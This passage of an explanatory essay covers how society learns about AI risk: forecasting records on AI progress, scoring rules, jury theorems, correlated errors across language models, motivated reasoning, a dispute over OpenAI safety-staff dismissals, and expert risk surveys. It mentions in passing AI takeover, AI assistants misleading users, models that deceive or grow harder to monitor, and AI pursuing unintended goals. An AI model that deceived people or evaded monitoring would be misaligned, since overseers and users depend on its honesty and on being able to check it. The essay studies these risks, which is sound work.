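That advice is harder to follow with AI if one possible mistake is a takeover, which nobody could reverse. It still works for many smaller choices. For example, a government can require a new licence for two years and then review the requirement, or a company can release a model to a few customers first.

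The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies similar reasoning to AI policy. Its 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma": AI develops faster than evidence about its risks emerges, so governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, and those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Better tests would help, but the report warns that a model's pre-release test results do not reliably predict how it will behave in use.

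The two dilemmas overlap, but Collingridge stresses the rising cost of changing a technology, while the evidence dilemma can arise even if that cost stays the same. In the second case, the right choice depends on how fast the hazard is growing compared with the evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. A precaution costs 10 units. If the danger is real, it does 5 units of damage when people act at once, and more the longer they wait. Acting now costs 10 units for certain plus a 20% chance of losing 5, or 11 on average. Waiting 18 months for conclusive evidence lets people skip the precaution if the danger turns out to be imaginary. The average cost of waiting is then:

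- about 5 units if the hazard doubles every 12 months, so waiting is better;
- 66 units if it doubles every three months, so acting now is better.

The numbers are invented, but they show that people with the same evidence can reasonably disagree about waiting because they expect different rates of growth. Getting evidence sooner can also change whether it makes sense to wait. If a good test settled the matter in three months instead of 18, the average loss from waiting would be only 4 units, even with the faster-growing hazard. This is one of the better arguments for investing in societal epistemics, because it holds whether or not the danger turns out to be real. If the danger is not real, quicker evidence spares people unnecessary precautions.

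Governments can also decide faster by agreeing beforehand what they will do if a test gives a certain result. Once the test is run, they would need to agree only on the result. However, the uncertainty that makes people want to wait also makes it hard to choose a good threshold for action ahead of time.

### Whether society will have time to learn

All of this assumes that people get some warning. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares several possible paths and argues that how much warning people get depends on the order in which AI changes the world.

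In what Forethought calls a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off very rapid progress. Superintelligence then arrives while institutions still look much like today's. If the explosion takes six months and a government needs 18 months to respond, the response comes a year too late. Only advance preparation can help, such as plans to automate safety research or coordinate a slowdown.

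On the "epistemics first" path, people first build AI into how they find information, make decisions and coordinate. By the time much more powerful systems arrive, those who use the right tools understand their situation better than anyone can today, and could avoid major unforced errors. Forethought warns that this path could also go badly if people's AI assistants mislead them. It also describes a third path, on which AI first speeds up the economy. People learn by trial and error to manage capable agents, but mass unemployment or new concentrations of wealth may leave them in turmoil.

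There are three arguments for planning around the sudden path. Progress may be too fast for other uses of AI to spread first. A few prepared people could make an unusually large difference in a crisis nobody else expected. The sudden path may also account for most of the total risk, even if it is less likely than the slower paths. For example, suppose it has a 25% chance of happening and a 40% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, while slower paths together have a 75% chance of happening and a 5% chance of catastrophe. The sudden path then accounts for almost three-quarters of the risk.

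Forethought replies that today's systems already seem close to able to change how people reason, and that technologies rarely advance in large jumps. Adoption can also be quick. In a newsletter version of the essay, *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, Forethought points out that about a billion people used chatbots weekly roughly three years after ChatGPT's launch. Some tools don't need many direct users, since journalists could pass on an AI system's forecasts much as they do weather forecasts.

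Forethought also doubts that people today can do much about the sudden path, though it calls this a subjective judgement. In the example above, if a project could remove 2% of the risk on the sudden path or 10% on the slower ones, working on the slower ones would prevent almost twice as many catastrophes. The dispute is therefore as much about what people can achieve on each path as about which path is likely. Forethought adds that people may be able to influence the order by speeding up tools for reasoning and coordination relative to the research that leads to superintelligence.

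The essay came out on 18 December 2025, a week after the faster trend began, by Jaffe and Sherburn's later estimate. That trend makes a sudden path somewhat more plausible than it seemed then, and forecasters still disagree about when AI will replace human researchers. But AI's effects in 2026 were noticeable. The Hugging Face incident was a "warning shot", in that it alarmed people without doing irreparable damage, and it prompted investigations on two continents.

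Even on a slower path, some learning can't be hurried. People have to wait a year to see how well an AI system forecasts events a year ahead. They can test it on past events, but the system may have seen the outcomes in its training data. So if people will need to trust a tool during an intelligence explosion, they have to start recording its performance well before one begins.

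## Noticing the danger: how well AI progress and AI risk have been forecast

Forecasters have made numerical predictions about AI progress in organised tournaments since at least 2019, and enough of the questions have resolved to compare their predictions with what happened. Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests of its capabilities. There is much less evidence on how well they forecast AI risk, because no AI catastrophe has happened and nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100.

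### Scoring a forecast

A common measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores:

- (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens;
- (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

A forecaster's overall score is their average across many questions. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The well-calibrated but unhelpful forecast of a one-third chance of rain every morning scores 0.22, hardly better.

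The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If the real chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right depends only on how unpredictable the event is. The second is the penalty for misjudging it, and is zero only if *p* equals *q*.

For rare events this penalty is tiny. Suppose the real chance of a disaster is 3% and a forecaster says 0.38%. The forecast is too low by a factor of about eight, but the expected penalty is only (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, which would be too small to distinguish from luck in a tournament. Telling the two estimates apart would take many comparable cases. In a hundred independent cases, the chance of at least one disaster would be 95% if the real risk were 3% per case, and 32% if it were 0.38%. Forecasts of human extinction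 can't be tested this way, because there is only one case and nobody would survive an extinction to score them.

Forecasters who score well on short-range questions may also be good at long-range ones, but their scores don't establish it. On a question that resolves in six months, a forecaster can count how often similar things have happened, lean towards the status quo and soon learn from the result. An AI takeover has no precedents to count, and the status quo is a poor guide to the year 2100.

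### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect the two kinds of question in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. They worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to share what they knew.

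By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. The institute compares forecasts with results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had underestimated AI, as the probabilities they gave to the results AI systems actually achieved make clear:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (reached in July 2025) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
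| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts were better than the superforecasters' in every row, but still poor. On a yes-or-no question about the olympiad result, the experts' 8.6% would get a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% a score of 0.95, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would get 0.25. The four results all depend on how fast language models improved, so they are more like one large surprise than four separate ones.

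By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen produced with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts may have done better than the superforecasters on AI because they understood it better, or because they expect more from new technology in general. The second explanation would also explain why they did worse on hydrogen.

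Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Educated members of the public did far worse, at around the third percentile of the participants. But individual participants generally failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute points out that many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, and both favour simple rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

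Participants last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their errors are therefore a fair measure of how well careful people could foresee the recent surge in AI, but less so of how well they would forecast today.

### Near-term accuracy and estimates of extinction

The median expert in the tournament put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. Months of structured debate, with rewards for persuading people, hardly narrowed the gap.

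The institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' near-term accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks, so near-term accuracy gives no reason to favour either side. Superforecasters badly underestimated AI progress, but the tournament gives little support to the inference that their low estimates of extinction are wrong as well. It gives no more support to people who cite the superforecasters' general record as a reason for calm. The test was weak, because 38 questions on subjects as different as bioweapons and hydrogen prices may be a poor measure of who understands AI.

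In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI in particular. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. The amount a crux can be expected to change someone's mind is limited, because their possible future beliefs, weighted by likelihood, must average out to their present one. For example, someone at 20% who sees a 30% chance of a worrying answer, and would then move to 34%, must drop to 14% after a reassuring one. If nobody can name an answer that would change their mind much, no result before 2030 is likely to settle the disagreement, whatever its cause.

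The tournament's next group of questions also comes due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in every area, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Before and after the tournament

Forecasters tended to underestimate AI's performance on tests even before ChatGPT. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from the platform Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by then. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors roughly cancelled, leaving no overall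 bias. The forecasts only narrowly beat chance and were worse than Metaculus's usual forecasts of numerical quantities. Prieto found no sign that questions due in about two years were harder than those due within one.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd compares more recent forecasts with 18 months of results. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI experts were somewhat closer. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Advances they expected within six months tended to take between six and eighteen. One of the largest errors was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI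 seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may take years to validate the result formally. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters had said AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and Todd agrees they were right. People who follow only benchmarks could therefore overestimate how quickly AI will change ordinary life, as some of Prieto's forecasters seem to have done in their predictions about research papers.

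Todd gives two fairly mundane reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores usually rise, where going from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. He thinks he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025. His article is less systematic than the tournament's analysis because he chose which forecasts to examine, but it covers a period when forecasters already knew about ChatGPT and most still underestimated progress.

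The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which includes AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Over the preceding nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's hardly moved from about 7.2.

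One of the panel's forecasts looked likely to be too low before the survey had even closed. METR measures the length of software tasks that models can complete by how long the tasks take human experts. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

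The superforecasters no longer expect slower progress than the experts. They expect models to manage eight-hour tasks at the same reliability by 2028, while the experts' median is 2030. The two groups nearly agree on AGI. The median member of each gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will accept that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Under the panel's demanding definition, AI would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

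### Revised dates for superhuman AI

The AI Futures Project, whose members study AI timelines full time, made errors in both directions. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research and reaching superintelligence within about two and a half years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At that stage, the group seemed to have overestimated the pace of progress.

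The AI Futures Project then moved its own forecasts earlier. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported only slightly earlier dates, and somewhat more confidence in them, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

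Less than three months later, the group changed its mind sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of reaching that multiplier by November. They now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI progress. That means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

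The group's first guess is that its model was wrong, though it has not yet worked out why, and an event with a 4% chance does happen one time in 25. The new forecast has weaknesses too. Lifland and colleagues published it in a hurry because they thought it was urgent. They acknowledge that it may contain errors, but doubt that these would change the main conclusions. METR's estimate covers only one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The group's several methods give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, but the methods are not fully independent, because they share some evidence, including METR's estimate and Anthropic's reports about its own staff.

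Other forecasters have moved the same way. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next month should move it now, so a well-calibrated forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable, and repeated revisions in one direction can be a warning sign. The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward in April, August and November. Three revisions are too few to prove a bias, and the group has also moved its dates later in the past. But together with the other misses, these revisions suggest that forecasters have been slow to respond to the evidence of acceleration.

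### How good AI forecasters are

Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster, wrote around August 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people at forecasting social and political questions. He now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has a stake in this, but public results support him. On 20 August 2026, a bot led the summer edition of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, and AI held five of the top ten places. When the contest ended in September, AI systems had taken the top two places for the first time (*Stižu superprognostičari*, Jutarnji list's 2026 Croatian translation of a report in The Economist).

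Metaculus runs a more careful comparison, a series of tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. The bots can't see the professionals' answers. A negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026, when there were 99 questions. The professionals did better on 64% of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

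*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The result is a near tie, but a sample of this size could hide a real but modest difference. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. Combining bots helps only up to a point. A team of all 274 scored −12.08 because the weaker bots lowered its score.

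The Forecasting Research Institute's own test, ForecastBench, gives similar results. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters by July 2026. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how superforecasters would have done on newer questions. It was planning a new round with them for the autumn.

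Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI system that follows prediction markets will change its forecasts whenever the markets move, even when they are overreacting to news. In its work for clients, it has not found language models as good as superforecasters, though it admits that the sample is small. It also notes that professionals have led by a wide margin in Metaculus's tournaments, which was true in most seasons up to mid-2025 but not in 2026. Its point about short-term questions holds up better, since Metaculus's spring questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter, all resolved within months.

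Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and asks how quickly its accuracy falls on other kinds. One kind is the conditional forecast, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A government deciding what to do about AI mostly needs conditional forecasts, such as how much a year's delay would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. They are hard to score because nobody sees what would have happened under the policy that wasn't chosen.

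### What the errors imply

The people in these tournaments were trying. Many had excellent records, the organisers paid for accuracy, and in the 2022 tournament they also paid people to help one another. They still missed the pace of AI. More effort of the same kind might therefore achieve little, and the arithmetic of averaging suggests why. If *n* forecasters have errors of the same size, with variance *σ*², and the correlation between any two of them is *ρ*, the variance of their average error is:

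*σ*² × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

If the correlation *ρ* between forecasters' errors is 0.5, averaging ten forecasts reduces the error variance to 55% of one person's, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to about 50%. Adding more people averages out each person's individual errors but not an error that everyone shares, such as the assumption that a recent burst of progress will fade.

The more hopeful reading is that forecasting tools have improved since most of these errors. Superforecasters have substantially revised their views of AI, and a government can now get a forecast from an AI system in the time it once took to recruit a panel. That should help officials notice many dangers sooner. It is uncertain whether this will help them predict the pace of AI progress, because AI forecasters earned their reputation on elections, company results and other short-term questions. They may also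 reproduce assumptions in the writing they were trained on.

A simpler remedy is to give trends more weight. Extrapolating the trend beat most participants in the 2022 tournament, and Todd would have done better on several benchmarks if he had trusted the faster trend. But an intelligence explosion is by definition a break from the trend, so extrapolation could work in most years and still fail when forecasts matter most. The AI Futures Project tried to allow for such a break but was still surprised by the speed-up it inferred in November.

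Forecasts of ability also leave out much of the danger. Someone could predict every benchmark score correctly and still have little idea whether the systems were safe, because a mathematics score, for example, doesn't measure whether a model will deceive its users. Frontier models are also becoming harder to oversee, according to the UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

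Officials can prepare before deciding which forecasters are right. Suppose an official gives 20% weight to the AI Futures Project's view and takes the middle of its range, a 50% chance that AI outdoes top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The other 80% goes to a view that puts the chance at 2%. The combined estimate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2%, or about 12%. The weights are invented, but even an official who thinks the earliest dates are probably wrong would still have reason to pay for preparations that take a year to put in place.

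## Agreeing on the facts: how separate judgements become shared knowledge

An official who trusts a forecast can start preparing alone, but laws, treaties and company policies usually need many people to accept the same facts. Groups sometimes get the facts right more often than any of their members would alone, but they can also stay wrong for years even when several members know better.

### When a majority knows more than its members

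In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than an individual. Suppose *n* people, an odd number, answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

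over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. If three people are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. With 11 people this rises to 75%, and with 101 to about 98%. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

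The result depends heavily on people judging independently. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all 101 people rely on one source, which is itself right 60% of the time. The majority is then right with probability 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 87%. Adding people hardly helps. Even with a million, the majority would be right only 88% of the time.

Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, treat shared evidence as the usual situation in courtrooms and on many expert panels. Jurors all hear the same witnesses. If the testimony is misleading, a bigger jury is more likely to be misled, so a jury's reliability can't exceed the chance that the evidence points the right way.

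Some questions mislead most people, even when they share no source. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that this creates a tension between the theorem's two assumptions, independence and competence. Suppose people are right 70% of the time on four questions out of five, and 20% of the time on the fifth. They are right 60% of the time on average, but a majority vote in a large group will get almost all the ordinary questions right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, so it will be right about 80% of the time. The pace of AI progress may have been a misleading question, since most forecasters erred in the same direction.

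### A public that asks the same few AI systems

Now suppose those 101 people stop relying on their own judgement and all believe one AI system that is right 90% of the time. Each person becomes more accurate, but the majority's accuracy falls from 98% to 90%. If they divide roughly evenly among three such systems with independent errors, the majority is right whenever at least two systems are, which is 97% of the time. This advantage disappears if the systems make the same mistakes.

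AI models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen at random among the wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A model that graded other models' answers tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them.

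Copies of one model add little independent judgement. According to *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their simulated market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that findings like these depend on how much agreement one expects from independent models. If some questions are harder than others, models will tend to fail on the same ones even without influencing one another. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, for example, Spiro (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 forecasting questions, far above the 0.1 to 0.3 he cites for people. But he defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster.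 If half the events happened and two people picked probabilities independently at random, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.86. His figure therefore can't show that the models share unusual biases.

When three chatbots agree, how much to trust their answer depends less on why they make errors than on whether they make the same ones. If a question misleads all three, consulting the second and third adds little.

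The comparison with 101 independent citizens also overstates how independent people's judgements were before chatbots, when many already got their news from the same places. Spiro looked for signs that forecasters on Metaculus had adopted the models' biases after ChatGPT's launch. Their forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but he could explain this as movement towards the truth. His test used 179 questions and had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated. These forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had less reason than most people to copy them.

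### When people resist the evidence

People may also reject a fact because accepting it would set them against their own side. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), Dan Kahan of Yale Law School and colleagues tested whether some Americans worried little about climate change because they knew too little science. They asked 1,540 adults to rate the risk from 0 to 10, tested their knowledge of basic science and their skill with numbers, and asked about their values.

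People with higher science literacy or numeracy worried very slightly less about climate change, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.09 respectively. If ignorance were the problem, they should have worried more. These averages combined two opposite trends. Concern rose a little with knowledge and skill among people who favoured equality and collective action, but fell among those who favoured hierarchy and individualism, so the two groups disagreed most where both scored highest. Kahan argues that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but a large effect on how their friends treat them, so clever people use their skill to defend the opinion their group expects.

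Kahan and colleagues tested this more directly in a later experiment, *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). Some participants saw made-up results for a skin cream. With the cream, 223 patients improved and 75 got worse, and without it, 107 improved and 21 got worse. The improvement rate was lower with the cream, 75% compared with 84%, but the cream looks good if one doesn't compare the rates. Other participants saw the same kind of numbers presented as the results of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Numerate people did well on the skin cream problem, but on the gun ban they did much better when the right answer suited their politics.

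The survey finding has held up better than the experimental one. In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics* (2017), Drummond and Fischhoff found a similar political split over climate change in other American survey data. But in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand did not find the link that Kahan's explanation predicts. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (Druckman and McGrath, 2019) adds that people who sincerely want the truth will also reach different conclusions if they trust different experts. A messenger they trust might persuade them, while someone defending a group's position might reject the message from anyone.

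Drummond and Fischhoff found little sign of the same split over nanotechnology or genetically modified food, so technical subjects don't always divide people this way. Teaching people about AI would probably do more good before opinions about it become a mark of political loyalty.

### When people keep what they know to themselves

In a meeting where everyone has doubts about a plan, each person may take the others' silence for confidence and stay silent too. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) describes an experiment in Riyadh in which correcting it changed behaviour. Most of the young married men who took part privately thought women should be free to work outside the home, but they underestimated how many other men agreed. The researchers told some of them the true figure. Of those men, 32% signed their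 wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the men who weren't told.

AI companies have further reasons for silence, because confidentiality rules forbid their staff to share some of what they know. In October 2026, there was a dispute at OpenAI over where those limits lie, after the company dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Korbak as OpenAI's technical contact for METR.

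OpenAI said that an inquiry had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose specific reasons or connect the dismissals with METR.

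Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he describes as part of his job. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that she had received this access for recruiting, had asked IT staff to remove it, and had reported it within minutes after accidentally opening a sensitive message. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed. The three deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They add that the company was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way.

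Both sides could be partly right. Someone can break a confidentiality rule in good faith, and a company can apply a genuine rule more strictly to people who cause it trouble. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for not publishing its evidence about individuals. Without that evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were fair.

The three fear that their former colleagues will now be afraid to speak. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because employees respond to what they think will get them dismissed. Fear would also make silence less informative to others. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system has a serious fault. If it does, five employees will notice, and each will independently speak up with probability 0.5. If nobody speaks up, the chance of a fault falls to about 0.8%. If fear reduces that probability to 0.1, the chance of a fault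 after silence is still about 13%. The letter asks OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would be useful whichever side is right about the dismissals.

The letter also expressed concern that OpenAI might use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much less access. OpenAI kept working with METR, and on 16 November it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its systems from inside the company. The assessors may publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information. But their access appears to fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. One outside researcher told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two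 of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public statement can create common knowledge, and so change what people do, even if each listener already knew the fact.

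A small puzzle shows how separate judgements can become shared knowledge. Ana and Ben each have a smudge on their forehead. Each can see the other's smudge but not their own, so both know that at least one of them has a smudge. A friend announces this to them both and asks whether either knows if their own forehead is smudged. Both say no. The friend asks again, and both say yes. Ana has reasoned that if her forehead were clean, Ben would have seen that and known at once that he had a smudge. He didn't know, so she must have one too. Ben has reasoned the same way from Ana's answer.

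Before the announcement, Ana could not have worked this out. She already knew there was a smudge, but her own forehead might have been clean, in which case Ben would have seen no smudge and would not have known there was one. From the announcement, she learned that Ben now knew there was a smudge too.

Shared knowledge also matters when people will act only if others do. Suppose five ministers each privately believe that an AI system is dangerous, and each will support an unpopular restriction only if at least two others do. If each reads the evidence alone, all five may stay quiet. If an adviser presents it to all five in one room, each knows that the others have heard it, and knows that the others know this too. They still have to trust one another to act.

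Petitions and open letters work partly in this way. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Several had voiced this worry before, but after the statement a politician could raise the subject knowing that colleagues had probably seen the same names. According to Korbak et al., 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", and each signature showed colleagues that they would not be alone in speaking about the subject.

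Public statements can also spread panic. A depositor who knows that a bank is solvent may still withdraw money after a widely shared rumour, because other depositors have heard it and may empty the bank.

### What AI experts agree on

For experts' agreement to guide anyone else, people need to know what the experts agree on. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a study of 272 experts from late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts judged 24 kinds of risk. They gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments took no additional measures. They also estimated the effect of "pragmatic" measures, meaning cost-effective efforts by companies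 and governments:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI systems pursuing unintended goals | 17% | 9% |

These numbers are less alarming than they look, because the study counted an event as a catastrophe if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion. Forecasting tournaments that asked about far deadlier events, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability of the 18 risks, and they point out that the outcomes are probably correlated. The estimates therefore can't be combined as if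 the risks were independent, which would imply at least an 85% chance of some catastrophe.

The experts agreed most about who should act. For nearly every risk, they held the developers of general-purpose AI and the bodies that govern it highly responsible, and judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable. They agreed much less about which risks were most worrying. When each expert chose three top concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of lists, and the loss of a shared sense of reality appeared on about 22%.

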